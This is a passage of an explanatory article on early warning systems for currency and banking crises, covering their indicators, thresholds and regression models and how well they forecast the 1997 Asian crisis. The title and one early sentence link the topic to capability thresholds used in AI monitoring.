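# Early warning systems for financial crises, their record before 2008, and what it implies for monitoring dangerous AI

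## What is an early warning system for financial crises, and why were they built?

An early warning system for financial crises is a fixed procedure that turns current economic data into a warning that a crisis has become more likely within a stated period. The best-known design comes from Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*. It tracks several leading indicators, which are quantities, such as exports and the exchange rate, that tend to behave unusually before a crisis. When one of them crosses a set threshold, that counts as a signal that a currency crisis may come within the next 24 months.

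Most of the early systems were built in the second half of the 1990s at universities, central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble and monitors its members' economies. The IMF began its own internal rating of countries' crisis risk, the Vulnerability Exercise, in 2001. Analysts already watched most of the same data, but Berg and Pattillo (2000) explain in *The Challenges of Predicting Economic Crises* that a fixed procedure treats every country alike, which leaves less room for preconceptions about how a particular country should perform. AI developers and regulators now set similar thresholds, levels of ability at which a system requires stronger safeguards, so the financial record is also of interest outside economics.

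### What counts as a crisis

Building or testing an early warning system requires a dated list of past crises, which is hard to draw up because a currency crisis is not the same as a devaluation. Eichengreen and Rose (1998), in *The Empirics of Currency and Banking Crises*, point to Taiwan, which devalued in October 1997 under no significant pressure from speculators. Other governments have kept their exchange rate despite heavy speculative attacks. A central bank defending a peg (a promise to hold the currency at a fixed rate) can spend its reserves of foreign currency, or raise interest rates until betting against the currency costs too much. If neither works, it lets the currency fall.

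Eichengreen and Rose therefore combine all three responses in one index of exchange market pressure, an idea that goes back to a 1977 model by Girton and Roper. The index is a weighted average of changes in the exchange rate, interest rates and reserves, each relative to a stable reference country, usually Germany. An extreme value marks a crisis. Many developing countries lack comparable interest rates, so Kaminsky and her co-authors used only the other two parts. In the form that Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, describe, the index for a given month is

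pressure = (% fall in the currency) + w × (% fall in reserves)

where the weight w makes the two parts equally variable. A crisis is a month in which the index exceeds its average by more than three standard deviations.

Suppose, for example, that monthly changes in a currency have a standard deviation of 2 percent and monthly changes in reserves have one of 8 percent. Then w is one quarter. If the two move independently and average zero, the index has a standard deviation of about 2.8, and the crisis threshold is about 8.5. A month in which the currency loses 10 percent and reserves hold steady scores 10. So does a month in which the currency holds steady but the central bank loses 40 percent of its reserves. Both months count as crises, even though the central bank successfully defended the currency in the second.

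The index is accurate only if the reserve figures are. Before 1997, Thailand had committed foreign currency in forward contracts and South Korea had lent part of its reserves to commercial banks, so both countries' official totals overstated what they could use.

Researchers identify banking crises mostly by counting events. *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) counts a banking crisis when there is both significant distress (bank runs, losses or liquidations) and significant government intervention. Intervention is significant if the authorities use at least three of six measures, which include nationalizing important banks, freezing deposits, and lending banks more than 5 percent of deposits and foreign liabilities. Very heavy losses are enough on their own, for instance when bad loans exceed 20 percent of all loans. By these rules, the world had 164 banking crises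 between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases.

The cut-offs rest on judgment, as Laeven and Valencia acknowledge, and they affect which warnings count as correct. Credit Suisse held 14.2 percent of Swiss banking assets when it failed in 2023. Emergency lending came to 4.5 percent of the banking system's liabilities and the state had almost no restructuring costs, so the episode does not qualify as a crisis. If a model had warned in 2022 of a Swiss banking crisis, its warning would count as a false alarm.

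Banking and currency crises often occur together. Reinhart and Kaminsky (1999), in *The Twin Crises*, found that banking problems typically come first, and that the currency's fall then makes them worse. One reason is that banks with bad loans cannot withstand high interest rates, so the central bank loses its main means of defending the currency. Another is that many banks and their borrowers owe dollars, so a devaluation raises their debts in local currency.

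### Mexico, Asia and the demand for warnings

Mexico went through this sequence in 1994. After the presidential candidate Luis Donaldo Colosio was assassinated in March, foreign investors grew nervous, but the authorities avoided raising interest rates sharply, probably because they feared for the banks. Reserves drained away and the peso collapsed in December. The next year output fell by 6 percent, Mexico's deepest recession in 60 years, and international rescue commitments came to nearly $50 billion. *Assessing Financial Vulnerability*, a book-length test of warning indicators by Morris Goldstein, Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart, gives this account and these figures.

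In June 1995 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial countries, met in Halifax, Canada. Their *Halifax Summit Communiqué* (1995) said that preventing financial crises required "an improved early warning system" and asked the IMF to strengthen its monitoring. The leaders placed much of their hope in publishing better data. A G7 background paper, *The Halifax Summit Review of the International Financial Institutions* (1995), called well-informed markets the best line of defence against crises.

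Two years later the markets had their test. Thailand devalued in July 1997, and within months the Indonesian and Korean currencies had collapsed as well. Hardly anyone had expected it. The IMF's growth forecasts from May 1997, which Goldstein and his co-authors set beside the outcomes, give an idea of the surprise:

| Country | Growth in 1998, forecast in May 1997 (%) | Actual growth in 1998 (%) |
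|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 7.5 | −13.7 |
| Thailand | 7.0 | −8.0 |
| Malaysia | 7.9 | −6.7 |
| South Korea | 6.3 | −5.8 |

Credit ratings did no better. Moody's rated Thailand's foreign-currency debt A2 in January 1996 and still rated it A2 on 24 June 1997, the month before the devaluation. The extra interest that lenders demanded on Indonesian, Malaysian and Philippine securities was flat or falling before the crisis. An outside review concluded that the IMF's monitoring had largely missed the weaknesses of every crisis country except Thailand.

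Goldstein and colleagues offer two explanations for why the markets gave no warning. Investors lacked accurate figures, as with the Thai and Korean reserves. They may also have expected a government or the IMF to rescue troubled borrowers, in which case the interest rate on a loan would reflect the rescuer's strength much more than the borrower's. Better data would help only with the first problem, so there was still a case for monitoring the economy directly.

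### What to watch

Which quantities to watch depends on what causes a crisis, and here economists changed their minds roughly once per crisis.

The oldest account is Paul Krugman's, in *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises* (1979). A government pegs its currency while the central bank keeps creating credit, typically to cover a budget deficit. The public wants to hold only a limited amount of money at the pegged rate, so it exchanges the surplus for foreign currency at the central bank. The money stock equals credit plus reserves, so if it stays constant while credit grows, reserves must shrink.

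In Krugman's model, the central bank loses its last reserves in a sudden attack rather than running down smoothly to zero. Obstfeld (1994), in *The Logic of Currency Crises*, explains why using a "shadow" exchange rate, the price of foreign currency that would prevail if the peg ended today with the reserves gone. This price rises as credit grows. While it is below the pegged price, anyone who bought up the reserves would lose money when the peg ended. Once it is above, buyers would make an instant profit, so each would try to buy just before the others. Speculators therefore attack when the two prices meet, and buy all the remaining reserves at once. The natural warning signs are budget deficits, fast credit growth and falling reserves. Chui (2002), in *Leading indicators of balance-of-payments crises*, adds two more from later versions of the model, the trade balance and the real exchange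 rate (the exchange rate corrected for price differences between countries).

This fitted Latin America around 1980 well, but not Sweden in 1992. Swedish reserves showed no downward trend through early June of that year, and a rich country can borrow more. Sweden's problems were a recession, rising unemployment, a budget deficit of 7.1 percent of output and banks that could not withstand high interest rates. In September the central bank raised its overnight lending rate to 500 percent a year and saved the peg. When speculators returned in November, the government abandoned the peg without a comparable defence.

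Obstfeld concludes that a government decides whether to defend its currency peg by weighing the harm of doing so against the benefit, and that the harm depends partly on what investors expect. In one of his models, the government has debts in its own currency and dislikes both high taxes and devaluation. If investors expect a devaluation, they demand higher interest. When much of the debt is short-term, the government must renew it at the higher rate, so its interest payments grow and devaluing becomes more attractive. If investors instead expect the peg to hold, interest rates stay low and it holds, so the same economic data can precede either outcome. An early warning system based on this theory would track conditions that weaken a government's willingness to defend the peg, such as unemployment, short-term debt and fragile banks.

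The 1997 Asian crisis did not fit either account well, since budgets were sound and inflation and unemployment were low. Economists turned their attention to banks and companies that had borrowed heavily abroad for short periods. If a country must repay more foreign currency in the coming months than it has in reserves, each lender has reason to pull out before the others do, as depositors do in a bank run. The ratio of short-term foreign debt to reserves became a popular indicator, though Berg and Pattillo note that none of the models from before the crisis had included it.

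Eichengreen and Rose come close to reading this history as a reason not to build early warning systems at all. They argue that the considerations that made governments reluctant to defend their currencies in the past may not be the ones that matter next time. In 1998 they listed property prices and the solvency of indebted companies among the possible future worries. Kaminsky disagrees in *Currency and Banking Crises* (2000). She examined 76 currency crises and 26 banking crises in 20 countries and found that almost none had followed a single piece of bad news. In Asia as elsewhere, the economies were already in trouble on several fronts. If she is right, a system that tracks many indicators can still work when the immediate cause of crises changes, provided that the new weakness shows up somewhere in the data it collects.

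### Right and wrong alarms

Once there is a list of crises and a rule for issuing signals, each month in each country falls into one of four groups. The numbers below are again invented. They cover 1,000 months, 200 of which fell within the two years before a crisis.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 80 (correct alarm) | 160 (false alarm) |
| No signal | 120 (missed crisis) | 640 (correct silence) |

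Two thirds of the signals in this example are false. The signals are still informative, because a crisis follows 33 percent of the months with a signal and only 16 percent of the months without one. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more crises. The right balance depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, which no statistical method can determine. If a government heeds a signal and prevents the crisis, that month is counted in the same cell as a month when the signal was simply wrong.

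The table treats a warning as a forecast of timing, since the crisis must come within 24 months. Many economists doubt that timing is predictable even in principle. If Obstfeld is right, a weak economy can carry on for years until something makes investors all act at once, and that trigger may have little to do with economics. Eichengreen and Rose give the 1992 French referendum on European union and the Chiapas uprising in Mexico as examples. Chui describes a reply by Morris and Shin, who showed in 1998 that this indeterminacy can disappear if each speculator sees the state of the economy slightly differently. An attack then comes when conditions fall below one particular level, but an outside observer would still need to know that level to predict the attack. Kaminsky, though confident in indicators, calls the exact timing of crises "an elusive goal".

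Predicting vulnerability is a more modest goal than predicting the date of a crisis. Berg and Pattillo speak of a "zone of vulnerability", in which an economy is weak enough that a change of mood could bring on a crisis, though one may never occur. To test such predictions, researchers rank countries by predicted risk before a period of turmoil and compare the ranking with how badly each country fared. A model can pass this test without predicting when a crisis will happen. A government could still use the ranking to decide which weaknesses to repair first, but it would be of little help to an investor deciding when to sell. However, according to Eichengreen and Rose, the models that rank countries best often rely on sudden losses of reserves or reversals of foreign lending, and by the time those figures are available, the crisis has usually begun.

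Whatever an early warning system is meant to predict, the choice of crises used to test it matters a great deal. In-sample fit measures how well a model accounts for the crises used to build it, while an out-of-sample test uses other crises. Because there are few past crises and many candidate indicators, a researcher who tries enough combinations will find some that match the past by luck. If 20 indicators are pure noise, on average one will pass the usual 5 percent test of statistical significance.

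Berg and Pattillo applied the harder test to three models from before 1997. They re-estimated each model on the data a forecaster would have had at the end of 1996 and compared its predictions with what happened in 1997. For the model by Kaminsky and her co-authors, they had to set the thresholds on data ending in April 1995, because a forecaster in April 1997, just before the Thai crisis, could not yet know whether any month after April 1995 would be followed by a crisis within 24 months.

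## How do the models turn economic data into a warning?

Economists in the 1990s built early warning systems in two main ways. Kaminsky and colleagues used the signals approach, which compares each indicator with its own threshold. Others used regression, which estimates from past data how several indicators together change the probability of a crisis. Both methods require someone to decide how much risk justifies an alarm.

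### From monthly data to signals

Kaminsky and her co-authors used monthly data for 20 countries from 1970 to 1995. Nine are in Latin America and four in Asia (Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand). The other seven are Denmark, Finland, Israel, Norway, Spain, Sweden and Turkey. In *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, Edison (2000) rebuilt the system at the US Federal Reserve and reported that the original data contained 72 currency crises. Such samples usually include only countries that have had at least one crisis, so crises are more common in the data than in the world as a whole.

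The researchers considered 15 indicators, picked because theory linked them to crises and monthly figures existed. They later added a sixteenth, the outbreak of a banking crisis. They measured most indicators as the percentage change over the past 12 months, which removes seasonal swings and makes countries comparable. They measured the real exchange rate as its distance from a long-run trend.

The threshold for each indicator is a percentile of the country's own history. If the threshold for export growth is the 10th percentile, the model signals in every month when growth is in the lowest tenth of that country's figures. The percentile is the same for all countries, but the corresponding value differs. In Edison's calculations, exports must be 0.8 percent lower than a year earlier to produce a signal in South Korea, 4.5 percent lower in Thailand and 6.5 percent lower in Mexico. For reserves,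 the threshold is a loss of 9.2 percent in Thailand and 49.5 percent in Mexico.

Jason Furman and Joseph Stiglitz objected to this rule in 1998. They argued that it is biased towards predicting crises in countries with a calm past, where even a small movement is extreme by local standards. These included the Asian crisis countries. Berg and Pattillo were not persuaded. They found no systematic excess of warnings for calm countries within the data used to build the model. They also pointed out, using an analogy they credit to Stiglitz, that a doctor may well ask whether a patient has lost weight rather than how the weight compares with a standard chart.

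With a threshold in place, let A be the number of correct alarms, B the number of false alarms, C the number of pre-crisis months without a signal and D the number of calm months without one. The 24-month window is somewhat arbitrary, as Edison notes, but it is the same for every indicator. The noise-to-signal ratio is then

ratio = [B / (B + D)] / [A / (A + C)]

The noise-to-signal ratio is the share of calm months with a signal divided by the share of pre-crisis months with a signal. An indicator unrelated to crises has a ratio of about 1, and one that never gives a false alarm has a ratio of 0.

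To choose the threshold, the researchers try a range of percentiles, moving in small steps from the most extreme 10 percent of months to the most extreme 20 percent. At each step they pool the months from all countries and compute the ratio. They keep the percentile with the lowest ratio.

The ratio also determines how much a signal raises the chance of a crisis. Before looking at the indicator, the odds that a given month precedes a crisis are (A + C) to (B + D). After a signal they are A to B, and a little algebra shows that

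odds after a signal = odds before / ratio

This is why researchers call an indicator useful when its ratio is below 1. Chui proves that a crisis is more likely than average after a signal exactly when the ratio is below 1.

### How strict should the threshold be?

Suppose a country has 240 months of data that include two crises. The 24 months before each crisis add up to 48 pre-crisis months, and the other 192 months are calm. The table compares two possible thresholds for the same indicator.

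| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-crisis months with a signal (A) | 24 | 5 |
| Calm months with a signal (B) | 24 | 2 |
| Pre-crisis months without a signal (C) | 24 | 43 |
| Calm months without a signal (D) | 168 | 190 |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Chance of a crisis after a signal | 50% | 71% |

Without any indicator, the chance that a month precedes a crisis is 48 in 240, or 20 percent. At the looser threshold, signals occur in half of the pre-crisis months and an eighth of the calm ones, a ratio of 0.25. A signal raises that chance from 20 to 50 percent. The stricter threshold has a much lower ratio, so its signals are more trustworthy, but it gives no signal in 43 of the 48 pre-crisis months, about 90 percent.

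Suppose a missed pre-crisis month does harm M and a false alarm does harm F. The total harm is 24M + 24F with the looser threshold and 43M + 2F with the stricter one. The looser threshold therefore does less harm when 19M is greater than 22F, or when a miss is more than about 1.16 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a false alarm leads to nothing worse than an unnecessary visit by IMF economists, and a miss leads to a year like Indonesia's 1998, the looser threshold is clearly preferable. But a false alarm is more harmful if the warnings are public and might frighten investors into leaving.

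Kaminsky and colleagues describe their thresholds as a balance between the risk of many false signals and the risk of missing many crises, but that balance comes largely from a search range that the researchers picked by hand. The ratio contains neither M nor F, and by the ratio alone the stricter threshold in the example is better. The search excludes that threshold because it produces a signal in only 7 of 240 months, or 3 percent, and the search considers only thresholds that produce a signal in at least 10 percent of months. In Edison's reconstruction, 9 of 14 indicators ended up exactly at 10 percent, and many of them would probably have ended up with stricter thresholds if the search had allowed it.

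Candelon, Dumitrescu and Hurlin (2009), in *Early Warning Systems*, criticise reliance on this ratio and borrow alternatives from credit scoring, the methods banks use to decide which borrowers to refuse. The simplest is total accuracy, the share of all months that the rule classifies correctly. In the example, the looser threshold gets 80 percent of months right and the stricter one 81 percent. A rule that never warns also gets 80 percent right, because most months are calm. Total accuracy treats a missed month and a false alarm as equally bad, which is a poor assumption when the event is rare and very harmful.

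Another of their measures, the Youden index, is the share of pre-crisis months with a signal minus the share of calm months with one. The looser threshold scores much higher on it, at 0.38 against 0.09 for the stricter one. This measure also has a built-in assumption about the relative harm of the two errors. Because there are four times as many calm months as pre-crisis months, each missed month counts as much as four false alarms. A government that knows how much harm each error would cause would do better to use those weights directly.

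Researchers can also compare models without picking a threshold. For each possible threshold, they plot the share of pre-crisis months with a signal against the share of calm months with one, then measure the area under the resulting curve (AUC). The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen pre-crisis month has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen calm month. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is useful for choosing between models, but the user must still choose a threshold for issuing warnings.

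Osband and Van Rijckeghem went to the opposite extreme from the strict threshold. In *Safety from Currency Crashes*, they searched data on emerging markets from 1985 to 1998 for combinations of economic conditions under which no currency crash had occurred, which they call safety zones. A country outside the zones may be in no danger, so using the zones alone as a warning system would produce many false alarms. They meant the method as one part of a two-stage system, where a long list of possibly vulnerable countries does less harm.

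### Which indicators did best

The next table shows the original results of Kaminsky and her co-authors, as Edison and Chui report them. The "crises signalled" column gives the share of crises with at least one signal in the preceding 24 months. Broad money is roughly cash plus bank deposits. The money multiplier is the ratio of broad money to the money that the central bank creates. "Excess" money is cash and current-account deposits beyond what the economy is estimated to need.

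| Indicator | Warning sign | Noise-to-signal ratio | Crises signalled (%) | Chance of a crisis after a signal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate | Overvalued | 0.19 | 57 | 67 |
| Banking crisis | Has begun | 0.34 | – | – |
| Exports | Falling | 0.42 | 85 | 49 |
| Stock prices | Falling | 0.47 | 64 | 49 |
| Broad money / reserves | Rising | 0.48 | 80 | 46 |
| Output | Falling | 0.52 | 77 | 49 |
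| "Excess" money | High | 0.52 | 61 | 43 |
| Reserves | Falling | 0.55 | 75 | 41 |
| Money multiplier | Rising | 0.61 | 73 | 40 |
| Domestic credit / GDP | Rising | 0.62 | 56 | 39 |
| Real interest rate | High | 0.77 | 89 | 34 |
| Export prices / import prices | Falling | 0.77 | – | – |
| Real interest rate minus foreign rate | High | 0.99 | 86 | 29 |
| Imports | Rising | 1.16 | 54 | 26 |
| Bank deposits | Falling | 1.20 | 49 | 25 |
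| Lending rate / deposit rate | High | 1.69 | 67 | 18 |

An overvalued currency is by far the most reliable sign. About 28 percent of all months in the sample precede a crisis, compared with 67 percent of the months when the real exchange rate signaled overvaluation. But no such signal came before 43 percent of the crises. Edison explains that some currencies stayed overvalued for long periods before a crisis, which produced many correct signals for those few cases and none for the others. The real interest rate, by contrast, gave at least one signal before 89 percent of crises but also a great many false alarms. Credit growth ranks only tenth, though later work on rich countries relies heavily on it.

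The share of crises with at least one signal is a generous measure, since one signal in the 24 months before a crisis is enough, while the share of pre-crisis months with a signal is harsh, because the threshold limits how many signals there can be. Edison gives the example of a country with 300 months of data and four crises, which has 96 pre-crisis months. If the threshold marks off the most extreme 10 percent of months, there can be at most 30 signals, so even a perfect indicator would miss at least 66 of the 96 pre-crisis months. In the worked example above, five signals cover few of the 48 pre-crisis months, but both crises still count as signaled if at least one signal comes before each.

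Two teams tried to reproduce the ranking with the same 20 countries and nearly the same method. The real exchange rate came first both times, with ratios between 0.22 and 0.25, but much of the rest of the ranking changed. Berg and Pattillo found that only 8 of 15 indicators had a ratio below 1, where the original study had found 12. Their ratio for stock prices was 1.75 instead of 0.47, which turned the fourth-best indicator into one of the worst. Edison's ratio for stock prices was 0.57. Berg and Pattillo also failed to match 14 of 76 crisis dates, and they found that small revisions to the IMF's published statistics could change the results a good deal.

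The definition of a crisis also depends on the sample. A month counts as a crisis if pressure on the currency is extreme by the country's own standards, so one enormous crisis raises the threshold for all the others. On data up to April 1995, Edison's version of the index shows five crises in Malaysia. Once the data include the collapse of 1997, those five no longer count, which leaves the method only one Malaysian crisis to learn from.

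### Adding up the signals

A government that follows 15 indicators needs some way to combine them. Kaminsky, who held that crises strike economies already in trouble on several fronts, proposed composite indicators for this purpose. The most widely used one gives each signal a weight equal to one divided by the indicator's noise-to-signal ratio:

index = S₁/r₁ + S₂/r₂ + … + Sₙ/rₙ

Here S is 1 if the indicator is giving a signal this month and 0 if not, and r is the indicator's ratio. To turn the index into a probability, the researcher looks up how often a crisis followed within 24 months of similar past values of the index.

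In Edison's expanded version, with 28 countries, the ratio is 0.26 for the real exchange rate and 0.60 for exports. A country with an overvalued currency, falling exports and no other signals has an index of 1/0.26 + 1/0.60, or about 5.5. A crisis followed 32 percent of the months with an index between 5 and 7, compared with 14 percent of those with an index near zero. The probability of a crisis is 51 percent for an index between 10 and 11, but only 29 percent between 11 and 12. Very high values are rare, so a few episodes probably account for the drop, and such probabilities shouldn't be taken too literally.

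The index may also count the same event twice, because the method judges each indicator separately. When a central bank loses reserves, the reserves indicator gives a signal, and the ratio of broad money to reserves often does too, since reserves are its denominator. With Edison's ratios, the two signals together add 3.8 to the index, as much as an overvalued currency does.

### Regression models

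A regression avoids this double counting by estimating the effect of each variable while holding the others constant. The IMF's *Leading Indicators of Currency and Banking Crises* names this as the main advantage of the method. The models usually take the form of a logit or a probit, which differ little in practice. In a logit, the researcher first computes a score z from the data and then converts it into a probability:

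z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

probability = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ)

The x's are variables such as credit growth, and the computer calculates the b's that best fit the past crises. The formula with e converts any score into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of −2 becomes 12 percent, −1 becomes 27 percent and 0 becomes 50 percent. The same bad news therefore adds more to the risk of a country that is already fairly vulnerable than to that of a very safe one. A probit uses the bell curve instead of this formula.

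Unlike the signals approach, a regression distinguishes between a slightly overvalued currency and an extremely overvalued one, even if both are beyond the threshold. It also allows standard statistical tests of each variable, which the signals approach does not. But a regression needs figures for all its variables at once, while the signals approach can use whatever data exist for each indicator. This matters when, as in Edison's sample, short-term debt figures cover only about a dozen crises.

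Jeffrey Frankel and Andrew Rose published the first well-known model of this kind for developing countries in 1996. They used annual data for 105 countries from 1971 to 1992 to try to predict currency crashes. They defined a crash as a fall in the currency of at least 25 percent that also exceeds the previous year's fall by at least 10 percent. This definition leaves out speculative attacks that a central bank fought off. They argued such defences are hard to identify, because reserves change for many reasons and many governments controlled interest rates.

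Because they used annual data, Frankel and Rose could study who had lent the money and on what terms. Seven of their 16 variables describe a country's foreign financing, including the shares of short-term debt, commercial bank loans and cheap official loans. The others include credit growth, the government budget, reserves, overvaluation, growth in rich countries and foreign interest rates. When Berg and Pattillo re-estimated the model on data through 1996, one additional point of overvaluation raised the probability of a crash by 0.17 percentage points, and one additional point on foreign interest rates raised it by 1 percentage point. Countries that received more direct investment, such as foreign-owned factories, had fewer crashes. Those with larger budget surpluses had more, the reverse of what Krugman's model would suggest. These coefficients reflect past correlations, and some will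 be flukes or proxies for something else.

With annual data, a warning may come months late, and a crisis near the end of the year may not show up in that year's average. The Asian devaluations of 1997 came so late in the year that none of them counts as a 1997 crash by Frankel and Rose's definition.

A regression also needs a cut-off above which a probability counts as an alarm. Berg and Pattillo's version of the Frankel-Rose model covers 464 country-years, of which 60 were crashes. At a cut-off of 50 percent, the model gives 16 alarms for the years used to build it, and 10 of them are correct. At 25 percent, it gives 57 alarms, of which 26 are correct. The lower cut-off therefore catches 16 more crashes but gives 25 more false alarms. The higher cut-off has the better noise-to-signal ratio, 0.09 against 0.18, although it misses 50 of the 60 crashes.

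In 1996, Jeffrey Sachs, Aaron Tornell and Andrés Velasco modeled which countries a crisis would hit, rather than when it would come. After Mexico devalued in December 1994, investors fled some emerging markets and spared others, and the three economists wanted to know why. They compared how far the currencies and reserves of 20 countries fell between November 1994 and April 1995. They proposed that investors flee a country if they expect that a run would force a large devaluation. Investors have reason to expect this when the currency is overvalued or banks have lent too freely, but only if the country also has too few reserves to pay departing investors and an economy too weak to bear high interest rates.

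To express "only if", the model multiplies variables together:

severity = b₁ + b₂·RER + b₃·LB + b₄·RER·LR + b₅·LB·LR + b₆·RER·WF + b₇·LB·WF + error

RER measures how far the real exchange rate had depreciated since the late 1980s, so a low value suggests overvaluation. LB is the lending boom, the growth of credit to the private sector from 1990 to 1994. LR equals 1 for countries with low reserves and 0 for the rest, and WF does the same for weak fundamentals. For a country with ample reserves and strong fundamentals, the effect of a lending boom is b₃ alone, which should be about zero. For a country with low reserves and weak fundamentals, it is b₃ + b₅ + b₇, which should be positive.

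The model accounted for 69 percent of the variation in severity, but it used seven coefficients for only 20 countries, which makes a close fit easier to get. At most about five of the 20 can count as having strong fundamentals, because a country must be both in the quarter with the most depreciated currencies and in the quarter with the smallest lending booms. The rest count as weak. When Berg and Pattillo ran the same regression on the same countries with revised figures, the exchange rate no longer had a clear effect in the vulnerable group. Unlike a list of thresholds, the model tests an explanation of why some countries suffer more than others. But it cannot predict when the next wave of crises will come, and applying it to that wave means assuming that the wave will resemble the one in 1995.

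Berg and Pattillo's own model stays closer to the signals approach. They kept its monthly data, its definition of a crisis and its 24-month window, but used a probit to estimate the probability of a crisis from all the indicators jointly. This let them test a basic assumption of the signals approach, that the probability of a crisis jumps when an indicator crosses its threshold, and they found little support for it. Their results give no reason to think that an economy just short of a threshold is much safer than one just past it, though a threshold may still be convenient for deciding when to act.

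IMF economists then reduced the model to five variables: currency overvaluation, the current account deficit (roughly, how much more a country spends abroad than it earns there), export growth, losses of reserves, and short-term foreign debt relative to reserves. This became known as the DCSD model, after the IMF's Developing Country Studies Division, where it originated. The main novelty was the debt ratio, which had been high in the countries hit by the Asian crisis. *Early Warning System* (Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky, 2000) reports that in mid-1997 short-term debt was 107 percent of reserves in Thailand, 160 percent in Indonesia and 300 percent in South Korea. But economists mostly took up this ratio after the crisis, so fitting the 1997 data is not evidence that a model that includes it can predict crises.

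By 2000 IMF staff were informally using the five-variable model to brief management. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) reports that they also followed several other models, with mixed results. Some of these came from private banks, which were interested in much shorter periods. Goldman Sachs, for instance, fed threshold signals into a probit regression to predict large falls in a currency within three months. That is useful to a trader, but it leaves a government little time to repair its banks or budget. Neither of the two basic methods, signals and regression, has since replaced the other. A later study, *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data*, still compares the signals approach with a logit regression, using 15 countries in Latin America, Asia and Europe.

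### Predicting banking crises

In 1998, Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache applied regression to banking crises. They used annual data and 31 full-scale crises, leaving out milder cases of distress. Low economic growth, high real interest rates and high inflation all raised the probability of a crisis. Credit growth and the ratio of broad money to reserves also mattered, while budget deficits did not. By contrast, Eichengreen and Rose, who studied the same question a year earlier, found that budget deficits had predictive power and credit growth had little or none.

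Reinhart and colleagues applied the signals approach to banking and currency crises in 25 countries. Overvaluation is again the best monthly indicator, with a ratio of 0.35 for banking crises and 0.22 for currency crises. Falling stock prices do equally well for both, at 0.46. The ratio of broad money to reserves is much less useful for banking crises (0.84) than for currency crises (0.51), while the money multiplier is more useful for banking crises than for currency crises. This makes sense because the multiplier rises when a government deregulates its banks and lets them hold smaller reserves against deposits, and deregulation often precedes banking trouble.

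Banking crises are harder to predict mainly because they are rarer. The sample contains 29 banking crises and 87 currency crises, and only about 10 percent of months fall in the window before a banking crisis. A signal from the real exchange rate raises the chance of being in that window to 24 percent, so about three out of four such signals are false. Even if the indicator were as good for banking crises as it is for currency crises, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.22, a signal would raise the chance only to about one third. Fewer crises also mean less data to learn from, and those data are harder to date because it takes judgment to say in which month a troubled banking system entered a crisis.

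Reinhart and her co-authors conclude that better predictions of banking crises require data on the banks themselves. They cite Liliana Rojas-Suarez, who in 1998 applied the signals approach to the accounts of individual banks in Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela. The best of her eight indicators was the gap between the interest rates a bank charges and pays, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.28, followed by rapid growth in borrowing from other banks, at 0.35. The worst was the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, the measure on which international bank regulation is based. It identified 7 percent of the problem cases, and its noise-to-signal ratio of 2.86 means that trouble was less likely than average when it gave a signal.

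## How well did the models forecast before 2008?

The Asian crisis of 1997 was the first big test for models that economists had already published. Berg and Pattillo tested three of them using only information available before the crisis: the signals approach of Kaminsky and colleagues, the annual regression of Frankel and Rose, and the model that Sachs, Tornell and Velasco had fitted to the aftermath of Mexico's devaluation. The signals approach did slightly better than guesswork, and the other two did no better.

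### Three models and the Asian crisis

Berg and Pattillo applied the signals approach to 23 countries over the 20 months from May 1995 to December 1996, producing 460 monthly forecasts. A crisis followed within 24 months of 122 of those forecasts. They counted an alarm whenever the composite index implied a probability of crisis above a cut-off, and tried two cut-offs.

| | Cut-off of 50% | Cut-off of 25% |
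|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 5 | 31 |
| False alarms | 1 | 52 |
| Pre-crisis months without an alarm | 117 | 91 |
| Chance of a crisis after an alarm | 83% | 37% |
| Chance of a crisis without an alarm | 26% | 24% |

The model issued almost no alarms at the higher cut-off. At the lower one, it flagged a quarter of the pre-crisis months, and 63 percent of its alarms were false. Someone who ignored the model and assumed the same crisis risk everywhere would have put that risk at 27 percent, so an alarm raised it by about ten percentage points, to 37 percent.

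So many correct alarms are unlikely to be luck according to a standard statistical test, but that test treats every month as separate evidence. A single country approaching a crisis can supply up to 20 of the 122 pre-crisis months, so those months could come from as few as seven countries, several of which were part of the same regional panic.

The researchers also ranked the countries by predicted risk and compared that ranking with how hard the 1997 turmoil hit each one. The table shows some of the ranks, where 1 is the most at risk or the worst hit.

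| Country | Actual severity | Signals approach | Signals approach, two indicators added | Sachs, Tornell and Velasco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 1 | 16 | 7 | 7 |
| South Korea | 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Indonesia | 3 | 18 | 11 | 14 |
| Malaysia | 4 | 8 | 13 | 6 |
| Philippines | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brazil | 9 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Argentina | 19 | 12 | 17 | 2 |

Across all 23 countries, the signals approach's ranking had a correlation of 0.54 with the actual ranking (1 would be a perfect match, 0 no relation) and accounted for 28 percent of the variation. That is respectable, but part of it comes from correctly placing quiet countries such as Uruguay and Israel at the bottom. The model was much less useful at the top of the list. Throughout 1996 it gave Thailand and Indonesia a crisis probability below 17 percent, in the same range as Argentina and Mexico, while the Philippines and Brazil were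 above 30 percent. Brazil did have a currency crisis in 1999, but this was outside the 24-month window, so the model's warnings about Brazil count as false alarms.

Thailand ranked low partly because the original model left out the current account deficit and the level of broad money relative to reserves (it used only the growth of that ratio), although economists already considered both important before 1997. With these two indicators added, Thailand moved from 16th to 7th, the correlation rose to 0.60, and the model caught 32 percent of the pre-crisis months at the lower cut-off. At the higher cut-off, it now gave no alarms.

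The Frankel-Rose model could not correctly predict any crashes in 1997, because none of the countries had one by its definition. So Berg and Pattillo could only compare its ranking of the countries with how far each currency fell. The correlation was 0.33 across 13 countries, which could easily be chance, and it dropped to 0.12 when they added variables that had improved the model's fit to past data.

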